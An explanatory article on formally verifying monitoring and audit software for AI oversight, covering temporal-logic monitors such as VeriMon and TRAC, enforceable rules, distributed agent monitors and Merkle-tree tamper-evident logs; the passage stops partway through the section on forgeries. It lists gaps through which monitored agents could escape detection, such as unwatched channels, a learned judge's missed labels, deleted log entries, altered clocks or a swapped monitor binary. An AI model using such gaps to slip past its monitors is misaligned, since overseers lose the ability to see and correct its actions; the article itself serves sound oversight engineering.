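# Formal verification of monitoring and audit software for AI oversight

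## What oversight software is and what a proof about it says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description of what it must do. Engineers have used it on operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries, where one mistake can undo the security of everything that depends on them. The same methods apply to oversight software, the programs people use to monitor an AI system, record what it does and test it. The proof then applies to the oversight software, not to the neural network being overseen.

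OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring first among three safeguards and acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover every training and inference run in which models used tools. Lawmakers also want outside checks. Tam, in *United States*, reports that Illinois has introduced annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent testing and verification at all stages of training, development and deployment, though no California law yet requires this.

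### Monitors, logs and audit code

A monitor is a program that reads the actions of another system and decides whether each breaks a rule. Its input is a trace, the time-stamped sequence of events it receives. For example, a trace might show that an agent opened a file at 14:03 and contacted a web address at 14:05. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages.) In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) treat the AI system as a black box with inputs and outputs, and define a rule as a function *f* from any finite sequence of input-output pairs to a verdict. A monitor is then a program that computes *f*. Their method uses three verdicts, "violated", "satisfied" and "neither yet", because the events so far may not settle whether a rule has been broken or satisfied. If the rule is that the agent must eventually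 pay every valid invoice, a month without payment does not violate it, so the verdict is "neither yet".

An audit log is a record of events, kept so that people can check later what happened. Alamdari and colleagues define a log auditor as a program that gives a verdict on the first entry, then on the first two entries, and so on to the end of the log. Any monitor can therefore serve as an auditor if someone runs it on each of these successively longer pieces. The verdicts are only as reliable as the log, so even a flawless auditor will miss a forbidden action if somebody has deleted the entry that records it.

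Audit code tests a model by sending it prompts or tasks, collecting the responses and scoring them. These tests cover only the situations their designers set up, which is one reason to have monitors too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, then built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

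In law, "audit" has a wider meaning. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that two statutes California's governor signed in September 2026 define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems required to comply with state law. A monitor could be one of those controls, so auditors might have to assess oversight software as well as use it.

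### Rules and learned judges

Much oversight software contains a learned judge, a machine-learning model that labels an action, for example as harmful. OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They escalate possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine tool actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. If a violation of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. The classifiers are learned, but the paging and the 30-minute limit are rules that could be written down exactly, which a proof requires.

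Suppose an agent may send a file outside the company only if a human approved that file in the previous 10 minutes, and the log must contain every send. If a manager approves a contract at 14:00, the agent may send it at 14:07 but not at 14:12, and may not send a different file at either time. To apply the rule, a program compares file names and subtracts times, and these operations are easy to state and to prove things about. Telling whether an event is a send may be much harder. If the agent has a single tool for sending files, each use of the tool is a send. If it can also paste the text of the contract into a web form, the company needs a way to recognise that as a send, and may well use a learned judge.

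Alamdari and colleagues use this split in their method, TRAC. A labelling function, which may be a language model, reads the history and lists the basic facts that hold at each step. A fixed procedure then works out what the rule still requires. Their soundness theorem covers the procedure. When TRAC reports a violation, no continuation of the history can satisfy the rule, and when it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. The theorem holds only if the labeller never assigns a wrong fact or misses a relevant one. A language model can't guarantee this, and the paper lists labelling errors as a limitation.

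The paper also tests giving the whole job to a language model instead, using logs from agents in three simulated settings: truck deliveries, cooking and school science. TRAC with small models doing only the labelling outscored the largest models acting as sole judges. Giving a judge a perfect list of the facts at every step did not reliably help it, which suggests that the judges struggled more with reasoning over time than with recognising events. In a separate experiment with artificial traces and a simple rule (A happens, and B happens at some later point), the smaller models began to lose accuracy once about 10 steps separated A from B. Frontier models handled that rule but lost accuracy on a more complex one. However, the researchers computed the right answers for the agent logs by running TRAC's own procedure on perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling mistakes.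 That is fair when the formula is the rule that people want enforced. Newer models have also overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the judges on those logs, so the gap may be smaller today.

### How a proof differs from a test

A specification is a mathematical statement of what a program must do, and the implementation is the code meant to do it. For the file rule, the specification of the monitor's verdicts might be that on every trace, the monitor reports a violation at a send exactly when the trace contains no human approval of the same file in the 10 minutes before it. The implementation could keep a table of the latest approval time for each file and compare that time with the time of each send. Since the code contains no statement about every trace, the proof has to show that it gives the specified verdicts on all of them.

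The proof can use induction on the length of the trace. Before any event arrives the table is empty, which is correct because no file has an approval. Suppose the table is correct after *n* events. If the next event is an approval, the monitor writes the approval's time into that file's entry. Otherwise the table doesn't change. In both cases the table is correct after *n* + 1 events, so it is correct after any number of events. The monitor needs only the latest approval for each file, because if that one is too old, all the earlier ones are too.

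The argument depends on an unstated assumption that later events carry later times. Suppose a human approves a file at 10:05, somebody sets the clock back, and a second approval arrives with the time 10:00. The table now holds 10:00, so at 10:12 the monitor reports a violation, although the trace contains an approval from 10:05. Anyone who writes the proof out in full will get stuck at this step and must either state the assumption or change the code.

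Testing runs the program on chosen traces and compares its verdicts with the expected ones. Even with only four possible events (an approval or a send, of either of two files) and fixed event times, there would be 4<sup>20</sup> traces of 20 events, about 1.1 trillion. A test suite samples these, while the induction covers them all. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper for the IEEE SecDev conference, compare proof with fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. Fuzzing gives assurance on the assumption that the program in use will never reach a state that it did not reach during fuzzing. They consider the chance that this assumption holds vanishingly small for any non-trivial program.

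Proofs about real code have too many cases for a human reader to check reliably, so people have them checked by machine, using a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. The user states the specification and supplies the proof steps, with some automated help, and the proof assistant accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of the logic.

The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. Klein (2009) and his co-authors proved that its C code is consistent with its specification. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. These are part of the proof's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but has not been proved to do so. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*,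 automated tools now check the compiler's output on some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there. About 340 lines of ARM assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code must still be trusted, along with the hardware and the proof checker.

Experience with seL4 fits this division. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, from boot code to assumptions about hardware. A functional-correctness defect is a departure from the specification, so the count of zero excludes behaviour that the specification allows but users would not want. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, some to exercise code outside the proof and others to check that the specification describes what they intended.

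### What it means to prove a system secure

In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team completed a further proof about seL4, showing that the kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between separate partitions of a system. Around that time the team wrote down what the theorem did not rule out, and within a month Anna Lyons had found an example. When the kernel switched from one program to another, it failed to clear one piece of processor state, which a program could conceivably use to signal to another program it was not supposed to reach. The theorem was still true of its model of the processor, which left out that state because the kernel never used it.

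Murray and van Oorschot define a proof of security as a mechanised and logically sound deductive argument about a formal model of a system. The claim that the deployed system is secure is inductive, so it rests on observation and a new observation can overturn it. A successful attack on a verified system therefore does not invalidate the proof, but shows that the model differs from the machine. For example, row-hammer attacks change memory cells without writing to them, so a model is inaccurate if it assumes that only a write to a cell can change it.

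The word "secure" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, every possible attack, or every attack open to someone with stated powers. A proof establishes the last, relative to a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. Murray and van Oorschot think non-experts take "secure" to mean safe from every possible attack. Experts can also find it hard to understand what has been proved. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

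What a proof does achieve, in a phrase they take from Herley and van Oorschot, is that it "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". An evaluator can set aside thousands of lines of code and examine a list. Murray and van Oorschot sort the entries on such a list by how far anyone can control them:

- Environmental assumptions concern the way people set up the system, and people can make them true, sometimes at a price. The information-flow proof for seL4 requires users to switch off the delivery of device interrupts. Under the file rule, the company might have to close every network route except the one it monitors.
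- Expectations about the attacker are beyond the defender's control. The authors warn of a moral hazard, since a weaker imagined attacker makes for an easier proof. The file rule needs an agent that cannot forge a human's approval.
- Domain hypotheses are supposed facts about the world, for example that memory keeps what a program stored in it or that the clock keeps time.

### From a correct monitor to trustworthy oversight

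People who cite a proof about a monitor usually want a conclusion about oversight. The reasoning that would take them there resembles a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts from a machine-checked proof that the monitor meets its specification, and concludes that people can trust oversight by that monitor, provided that:

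1. The specification states what the overseers need. The file rule as worded lets an agent with one approval send the same file to twenty recipients.
2. The code outside the proof is correct. If the program that turns network traffic into events misreads a file name, the monitor will check the wrong file.
3. The proof is valid and survives compilation, so that the checker has accepted no false step and the machine code behaves as the verified source code does.
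4. The monitor sees every relevant action. A file that leaves through an unwatched channel produces no event, and so no verdict.
5. The running program is the proved one. An operator might have installed an older version, or an altered one; remote attestation, a signed report of what a machine has loaded, is evidence on this point.
6. The hardware behaves as assumed. One flipped bit in the table of approvals can turn a refusal into a permission.

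A learned judge falls under the second premise, because its labels come from outside the proof and the monitor uses them without checking them. If the judge fails to label an action, the monitor can miss it as completely as if it had happened on an unwatched channel.

Some of the proof's premises matter more than others. An agent that finds one unwatched channel doesn't make the verdicts on other channels less reliable, but the proof supports none of the monitor's verdicts if the wrong program is running. Murray and van Oorschot expect a proof to keep some of its value when one of its many assumptions fails, at least for large verification projects, but they leave open whether anyone can yet measure how much.

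## Proving that a monitor gives the right verdicts

A single proof can cover all of a company's rules if the company writes them in a formal language and builds one monitor that accepts any of them. If it wrote a separate monitor for each rule, each monitor would need its own proof. VeriMon, which Schneider, Basin and colleagues presented in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), is a single monitor of this kind, with a correctness proof in Isabelle.

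Several earlier projects had verified monitors for moving machines. Copilot is a NASA-funded framework for monitoring flight software. Its developers used model checking, an automated search for states in which a program goes wrong, to gain confidence in their monitors. ModelPlex generates monitors for physical systems such as vehicles and guarantees that they are correct, and VeriPhy extends that guarantee with a verified compiler. The file rule is mostly a time limit, and Schneider and colleagues point out that the logic behind ModelPlex and VeriPhy can't easily express time limits between events.

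### The file rule as a formula

VeriMon's formulas are written in metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that a formula can refer to earlier and later events, and "metric" means that it can state how much earlier or later. "First-order" means that variables can stand for any file or person, so one formula covers every file the company has.

An event has a name and a list of parameters. For example, Approve(mia, f1) is Mia's approval of the file f1. With times in seconds, the file rule becomes:

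Send(*a*, *f*) → ONCE<sub>[0,600]</sub> ∃*h*. Approve(*h*, *f*)

If agent *a* sends file *f*, then a human *h* approved *f* at most 600 seconds earlier. This rule must hold at every position in the trace, for all values of *a* and *f*.

The logic gives each formula an exact meaning. A trace is an infinite sequence of positions, and position *i* has a time-stamp τ<sub>*i*</sub> and a finite set of events that happened together. Approve(*h*, *f*) holds at position *i* if that event is in the set. The main operator for the past is SINCE. The formula α SINCE<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> β holds at position *i* if there is a position *j* ≤ *i* such that:

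- the time between them, τ<sub>*i*</sub> − τ<sub>*j*</sub>, lies between *a* and *b*;
- β holds at *j*;
- α holds at every position after *j*, up to and including *i*.

ONCE is the special case of SINCE in which α is always true. The general form is useful if people can withdraw an approval. The company would then replace the right-hand side of the rule with (¬∃*g*. Revoke(*g*, *f*)) SINCE<sub>[0,600]</sub> (∃*h*. Approve(*h*, *f*)), so that an approval stops counting once anybody revokes it.

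These definitions settle cases that the English wording leaves open. Events at the same position have no order, so a send complies if the approval is in the same set, even if the human clicked just after the file was sent. Changing the interval to [1,600] would rule out these late approvals, but it would also reject a valid approval given earlier in the same second. A finer clock would be a better fix.

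VeriMon lists the values for which a formula holds, so to find violations the company gives it the negated rule:

Send(*a*, *f*) ∧ ¬ONCE<sub>[0,600]</sub> ∃*h*. Approve(*h*, *f*)

VeriMon keeps its answers in finite tables, so it accepts only formulas whose answers are sure to be finite. It would reject ¬Approve(*h*, *f*) on its own, because that formula holds for the infinitely many pairs of name and file that have no Approve event in the event set. It accepts the negated file rule because Send supplies the values of *a* and *f*, and the negated part only removes some of them. VeriMon also rejects formulas that refer to the future without a time limit, so it could not monitor the rule that an agent must eventually send every approved file.

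### Running the rule by hand

For the negated file rule, VeriMon's state is a list with one entry for each recent time-stamp, and each entry holds the set of files that humans approved at that time. When a new position arrives with time-stamp *t*, the monitor's step function updates the list and produces the verdicts:

1. It deletes every entry more than 600 seconds older than *t*.
2. It adds an entry for *t* with the files approved at this position, which may be none.
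3. It takes the union of all the entries, which gives the files that have a valid approval.
4. It lists the sends at this position and removes those whose file is in the union. Any that remain are violations.

Suppose Mia approves f1 at 100 seconds, and an agent called bot then sends f1 at 400, f2 at 500 and f1 again at 800.

| Time | Event | State after the update | Validly approved | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
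| 100 | Approve(mia, f1) | 100: {f1} | f1 | none |
| 400 | Send(bot, f1) | 100: {f1}, 400: { } | f1 | none |
| 500 | Send(bot, f2) | 100: {f1}, 400: { }, 500: { } | f1 | violation by bot with f2 |
| 800 | Send(bot, f1) | 400: { }, 500: { }, 800: { } | none | violation by bot with f1 |

The send at 400 is allowed because the approval is 300 seconds old. Nobody has approved f2, so the send at 500 is a violation. By 800 the approval of f1 is 700 seconds old and the first step has deleted it. The approval would still have counted at 700, when it was 600 seconds old, because the interval includes both endpoints. Each output contains the position in the trace and the values of *a* and *f*, so an investigator can see which agent sent which file.

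For a longer formula, VeriMon keeps a piece of state like this for each temporal operator and works from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. The file rule looks only at the past, so the monitor gives each verdict as soon as it receives the event. Rules about the future take longer to check. Suppose a rule requires a log entry within 60 seconds of each send. When bot sends f1 at 400, the entry may still come, so the monitor holds the send in its state. It reports a violation only once it receives a position with a time-stamp later than 460. If the whole system goes quiet after the send, no such position arrives and the monitor can't report the violation. A company using such a rule would therefore want to feed the monitor a regular clock signal.

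### The invariant and the theorem

An invariant is a statement about a program's state that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. The induction in the previous section used the invariant that the table of approvals is correct after *n* events. For the file rule, VeriMon's invariant is that the list covers exactly the time-stamps of the last 600 seconds, and that the entry for each time contains *f* exactly when some human approved *f* at that time.

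The invariant in the Isabelle proof has to cover every formula the monitor accepts. It requires each stored table to contain exactly the values for which the corresponding part of the formula holds. It also has to describe the monitor's progress. If one half of a formula concerns the past and the other half the future, the monitor can evaluate the first half at positions where it still needs later events to evaluate the second. It stores the early results in a buffer, and the invariant specifies which positions the buffer covers. The logic defines the meaning of a formula on infinite traces, but at any point a monitor has received only finitely many events. The invariant therefore has to hold for every infinite trace that starts with the events received so far.

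The main theorem has two parts. First, the initial state meets the invariant. Second, if a state meets the invariant and the next time-stamp is not earlier than the last one, the state after the step also meets the invariant. The time-stamp condition is the assumption about the clock that the hand proof left unstated.

The second part of the theorem also specifies what each step outputs. Let *V*(π) be the set of verdicts due after the monitor has received the events π. When a new set of events *e* arrives, the step outputs the verdicts in *V*(π followed by *e*) that are not in *V*(π), so the monitor reports each violation once. Running the monitor over a stored log π from start to finish therefore gives exactly *V*(π), so the same proof covers audits as well as live monitoring.

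It remains to show that the verdicts in *V* are the right ones, and Schneider and colleagues prove this in a separate lemma:

- *V* is sound. If it contains a verdict, the formula really does hold for those values at that position. With the negated file rule, every reported violation is a real one.
- *V* is eventually complete. If the events so far make a violation certain, however the trace continues, the monitor will report it after some finite number of further positions.

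The word "eventually" matters for the 60-second logging rule, especially in an audit, but not for the file rule, where the verdict is immediate. If the log ends at 430, the auditor gets no verdict on a file sent at 400, and should not treat the lack of a verdict as a sign that the agent complied.

To know what all this establishes, a person has to understand the definition of when a formula holds. In the paper's version of the logic, this definition has seven clauses, one for each way of building a formula. The theorem connects the monitor to this definition, which is much shorter than the monitor itself.

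### The program and its speed

The Isabelle definitions and proofs come to about 3,000 lines, which Schneider and colleagues call a modest effort. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026) makes both public, so anyone with Isabelle can recheck the proof. Isabelle's code generator turned the definitions into about 2,800 lines of OCaml, an ordinary programming language.

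The team then put this code inside MonPoly, an established but unverified monitor. VeriMon uses a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm. They reused MonPoly's parsers, which read the formula and the log, and wrote about 130 lines of code to connect the pieces. The proof covers neither the parsers nor the connecting code.

On a formula with both past and future operators, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second and the original MonPoly about 23,000. Most of the difference comes from VeriMon's simpler data structures. VeriMon's speed may still be enough for overseeing AI agents. It could handle about 4,000 agents if each took one action a second, though the speed depends heavily on the formula and on how many events the monitor has to remember.

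### Testing other monitors against the verified one

Researchers can also use a verified monitor to test faster monitors that have no proof. In differential testing, they give several programs the same input and compare the outputs. When the outputs differ, they usually have to work out which program is wrong. If one of the programs is a verified monitor such as VeriMon, they have good reason to check the others first.

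Schneider and colleagues compared VeriMon with MonPoly and with DejaVu, another monitor for first-order rules. They generated 1,000 random formulas for each combination of two to five operators and up to six variables, and ran each formula on four random traces, the longest with 100 positions. Each comparison used only formulas that both monitors could handle.

MonPoly had two errors. After reading a whole trace, it sometimes reported an extra violation at a position beyond the end. It also gave wrong results for certain formulas that combine an event with a negated SINCE about the same kind of event but with the variables in a different order. The second error was in a heavily optimised part of the code, where the researchers had expected to find mistakes.

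DejaVu differed from VeriMon in three ways, all involving equations such as *x* = 24. The mildest was that it could not read formulas made up only of arithmetic comparisons. Second, when a variable appears in an arithmetic comparison, DejaVu considers only values that have already occurred in the trace. This is a documented design choice, and it means a formula can hold under DejaVu's definition and fail under the standard one. The third difference involved a formula that amounts to requiring the event P(24). A trace without that event violates the formula under both definitions, but DejaVu reported no violation because it left the formula's own 24 out of the values it considered.

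The researchers regard DejaVu's problems as arguably less severe than MonPoly's. For oversight, I would rank them differently if a rule used such an equation, because missing a violation so that it never gets reviewed is worse than wasting a reviewer's time on an invented violation at a position that doesn't exist.

These tests would also miss a parsing mistake, because VeriMon uses MonPoly's parsers and the mistake would affect both programs in the same way.

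### Faster monitors and checked verdicts

*A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, describes VeriMon's successor, VeriMon+, which accepts more rules and is much faster on some of them. It can count and add, so a company could set a rule limiting the number of files an agent sends in an hour. It also accepts patterns of events, and one of the paper's examples is a user who logs in after entering three wrong passwords within 600 seconds. In the older logic, a formula for this pattern would have to list every way of dividing the 600 seconds between the steps, which makes 180,901 cases.

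Some of the extra speed comes from how VeriMon+ stores past events. VeriMon takes the union of all its stored tables at every step. VeriMon+ also keeps a map from each value to the latest relevant time at which it occurred, and reads the answer from that map. For the file rule, the map is the table of latest approval times used in the previous section. VeriMon+ also improves how rules that combine several kinds of event are checked. It combines all the tables together, column by column, because combining two at a time can produce an intermediate table far larger than the final answer.

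The team reused the original proof for the new way of storing the past by proving that each operation on the new state matches the corresponding operation on the old, simpler one. Even so, the whole development grew to roughly 15,000 lines of Isabelle.

The gain in speed depends on the rule. The researchers used traces of 60 time units and varied the number of events in each. On a formula designed to produce large intermediate tables, with 1,000 events per time unit, VeriMon+ took 2.5 seconds and MonPoly took 38.0, while the first VeriMon ran out of stack memory. On a formula that finds the most frequent value, with 100 events per time unit, MonPoly took 0.3 seconds and VeriMon+ took 29.9. At 200 events, VeriMon+ exceeded the one-minute limit. For patterns of events without variables, Hydra, a specialised monitor, was more than 100 times faster at 1,000 events per time unit. A company would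 therefore have to test its own rules to decide whether a verified monitor is fast enough.

More differential testing revealed further errors in MonPoly. One affected rules about the largest or smallest value in a period that ended before the present. MonPoly's special algorithm for these rules did not correctly remove old values.

Another approach is to leave the monitor unverified and check its output. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a monitor called WhyMon, which explains each verdict with a proof tree. For the send of f1 at 800, the explanation would have to point to the send and show that none of the positions in the previous 600 seconds contains an approval of f1. A checker that has been proved correct in Isabelle then checks whether the explanation is valid. Developers can optimise WhyMon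 as they like, since the checker should reject any wrong verdict. But the checker can only examine explanations it receives, so somebody still has to notice if one is missing.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

VeriMon reports violations, but a company may want to prevent them. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch each step of a system and stop the system just before a step that would break a rule. (Fred Schneider is not the Schneider who worked on VeriMon.) The paper shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens".

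Schneider argues that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. First, because the monitor observes a single execution, whether an execution breaks the rule must depend on that execution alone. This excludes a ban on information flow, because whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. Second, once an execution has broken the rule, nothing that follows may repair it, because the system may halt before it reaches the later steps. Third, the monitor must be able to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which a monitor can enforce by recording only whether the system has read a file yet.

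Suppose the company requires a human to eventually review every file an agent sends. As with the invoice rule in the previous section, no finite trace breaks this rule, so a monitor never has grounds to stop anything. Schneider notes that a similar rule, that nobody should wait forever for a resource, becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum waiting time. The company could likewise require a review within one hour.

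However, a deadline alone does not make the rule enforceable. Schneider noted that some safety properties cannot be enforced, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, explains why deadlines are among them. The paper separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In one example, a delivery must follow every request within three time units. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the system has still complied, so the monitor must not stop it. The next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick. By contrast, a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because only a login would break this rule, and the monitor can refuse logins.

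The company can use the same idea by attaching its deadline to something the agent does. The new rule would be that no agent may send a file while an earlier file has waited more than an hour for review. A violation is then:

Send(*a*, *f*) ∧ ∃*b*. ∃*g*. (¬Review(*g*)) SINCE<sub>[3601,∞)</sub> Send(*b*, *g*)

The monitor can enforce this by refusing the new send. It cannot make anyone do the review, but it can stop unreviewed files from accumulating after the hour has passed. The original file rule doesn't need this change because only a send can break it.

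To enforce a rule rather than report on it, the monitor must receive each action before the agent carries it out, and a separate program must act on the verdict. If the monitor refuses a send but the attempt stays in its state as though it had happened, then under the review rule the monitor would wait for a human to review a file that nobody sent, and an hour later it would start refusing all other sends. The separate program could avoid this by restoring the monitor's previous state after each refusal. VeriMon's theorem covers the monitor's verdicts but not that program.

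A mechanism can trivially enforce any safety property by allowing nothing. Basin and colleagues therefore require an enforcement mechanism to be not only sound but also transparent, meaning that it must not stop an execution that complies with the rule.

### Rules for several agents at once

VeriMon reads a single trace whose time-stamps never decrease. When several agents work in parallel and exchange messages, an agent that has to make a decision may not have such a trace available. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a monitor for this situation. The monitor is part of ZipperGen, a framework for coordinating agents based on large language models, and it evaluates a condition whenever an agent reaches a branch or loop that depends on one.

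In Bollig's main example, one agent tests a software patch, another scans it for security problems, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge only if the tests passed with no later failure, the scan cleared the patch with no later critical finding, and both results concern the version it is about to merge. The logic has a SINCE operator like VeriMon's and another that moves from the current event to the latest visible event of a different agent. An event is visible to the Committer if a chain of messages could have carried information about it to the Committer.

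Each agent's monitor counts the events visible to it from every other agent. It also stores whether each part of the condition held at the latest of those events, along with any variables needed to evaluate the condition. Every message carries a copy of this information. The receiving monitor compares the counts and copies the entries for any agent whose count is higher in the message. It then adds one to its own agent's count and evaluates the condition. If two messages arrive in the wrong order, the older one can't overwrite newer entries, because its counts are no higher.

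Bollig checked in Lean the theorem that, at every event, the monitor computes the value "true" for a condition exactly when the condition holds there according to the logic. As with VeriMon, the proof uses an invariant about the stored information. The theorem assumes that each message delivers the sender's information unchanged and that the agents' stored variables change as the model describes.

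Bollig's Lean proof covers less of the running program than VeriMon's theorem does. It shows that the algorithm is correct in an abstract form, where the stored information is a mathematical function and truth values are logical propositions. It does not cover the finite tables or the evaluation of conditions as true-or-false values in a program. The prototype was written in Python rather than generated from the Lean definitions, so it could contain a mistake that the proof would not reveal.

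"Correct" also has a narrower meaning here than an overseer might expect. Suppose the tests pass, the Committer receives that result, and a later test then fails. Until the message about the failure arrives, the condition still holds and the Committer may merge the broken patch. The monitor's verdict is still correct under the theorem, because the failure was not yet visible to the Committer. A central monitor that saw all events in the order they occurred would have blocked the merge. A company that needs such merges blocked would have to make agents wait for the latest results.

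The monitor adds little overhead for a workflow of this size. With four agents, it took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate benchmark, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

Bollig also asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write conditions from short English descriptions, three times for each of two tasks. All six final versions gave the expected results. In one run, the coding agent first put SINCE in the wrong place, so the condition checked the history of the agent making the decision instead of the agent it was meant to check. The coding agent's tests exposed the mistake. The theorem could not have exposed it, because the mistaken formula was also a valid condition and the monitor would have evaluated it correctly.

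## Proving that a log cannot be changed unnoticed

A verified monitor that audits a log will still miss a violation if somebody has deleted the entry that records it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a log's operator from altering or destroying it, so they try to make the log tamper-evident, meaning that other people can detect the change.

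### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function *H* turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, has 32-byte outputs. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output, and with a good hash function nobody can find one in practice. An auditor who keeps the hash of a log can later check a copy of the log by hashing it and comparing the two hashes, but needs the whole log to do so.

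In a hash chain, the operator joins each new entry *e*<sub>*i*</sub> to the previous hash and hashes the result:

*C*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*C*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows the other. Suppose an auditor holds *C*<sub>4</sub>, the latest hash of a four-entry log, and wants proof that *e*<sub>3</sub> is the third entry. The operator sends *C*<sub>2</sub>, *e*<sub>3</sub> and *e*<sub>4</sub>. The auditor computes *C*<sub>3</sub> from *C*<sub>2</sub> and *e*<sub>3</sub>, then *C*<sub>4</sub> from *C*<sub>3</sub> and *e*<sub>4</sub>, and compares the result with the stored value.

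Such a proof has to cover every entry after the one it concerns. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million entries, the proof for a random entry takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

### A Merkle tree with four entries

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing the entries in pairs. Take the trace from the previous section as the log:

- *e*<sub>1</sub>: Approve(mia, f1) at 100
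- *e*<sub>2</sub>: Send(bot, f1) at 400
- *e*<sub>3</sub>: Send(bot, f2) at 500
- *e*<sub>4</sub>: Send(bot, f1) at 800

The operator first hashes each entry with a 0 in front of it, which gives *a* = *H*(0 ‖ *e*<sub>1</sub>) and, in the same way, *b*, *c* and *d*. The next level combines these hashes in pairs, with a 1 in front:

*p* = *H*(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*) and *q* = *H*(1 ‖ *c* ‖ *d*)

The root combines the two pairs:

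*R*<sub>4</sub> = *H*(1 ‖ *p* ‖ *q*)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log with a given root. For the third entry, the operator sends *e*<sub>3</sub> together with *d* and *p*. The auditor, who holds *R*<sub>4</sub>, then does three calculations:

1. *c* = *H*(0 ‖ *e*<sub>3</sub>)
2. *q* = *H*(1 ‖ *c* ‖ *d*)
3. *H*(1 ‖ *p* ‖ *q*), which should equal *R*<sub>4</sub>

If the operator had changed f2 to f1 in the third entry, *c* and every hash above it would be different. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries.

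The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 26 levels holds about 67 million entries and one with 27 holds about 134 million, so a proof for a log of 80 million entries needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced proofs of about 3 KB for a log of this size, partly because each proof also contained the path to the newest entry.

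A consistency proof shows that a log extends an earlier version of itself. When the log had two entries, its root *R*<sub>2</sub> was *H*(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*), which equals *p*. An auditor who kept *R*<sub>2</sub> needs only *q* from the operator. If *H*(1 ‖ *R*<sub>2</sub> ‖ *q*) equals *R*<sub>4</sub>, the four-entry log begins with the same two entries in the same order.

Other sizes take a few more hashes. With three entries, the root was *R*<sub>3</sub> = *H*(1 ‖ *p* ‖ *c*). To prove that the four-entry log extends this one, the operator sends *p*, *c* and *d*. The auditor computes *R*<sub>3</sub> from *p* and *c*, and *R*<sub>4</sub> from all three. Both calculations use the same *p* and *c*, so the two logs begin with the same three entries. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) works through the step from 7 entries to 13, which takes six hashes.

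Without the 0s and 1s, a two-entry log whose entries were the strings *a* ‖ *b* and *c* ‖ *d* would have the same root as the four-entry log, and the operator could pass one off as the other without finding a collision. Bitcoin's Merkle tree had a different flaw, which nobody noticed for three years. When a list had an odd length, the software used the last hash twice, so a list of three transactions had the same root as that list with its third transaction repeated.

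### Why a forgery needs a collision

Suppose an auditor holds the root of a log, and somebody gives the auditor a false entry for some position, along with hashes that pass the check. By the security theorem for inclusion proofs, anyone who has the forgery and the real log can then quickly compute a collision in *H*.

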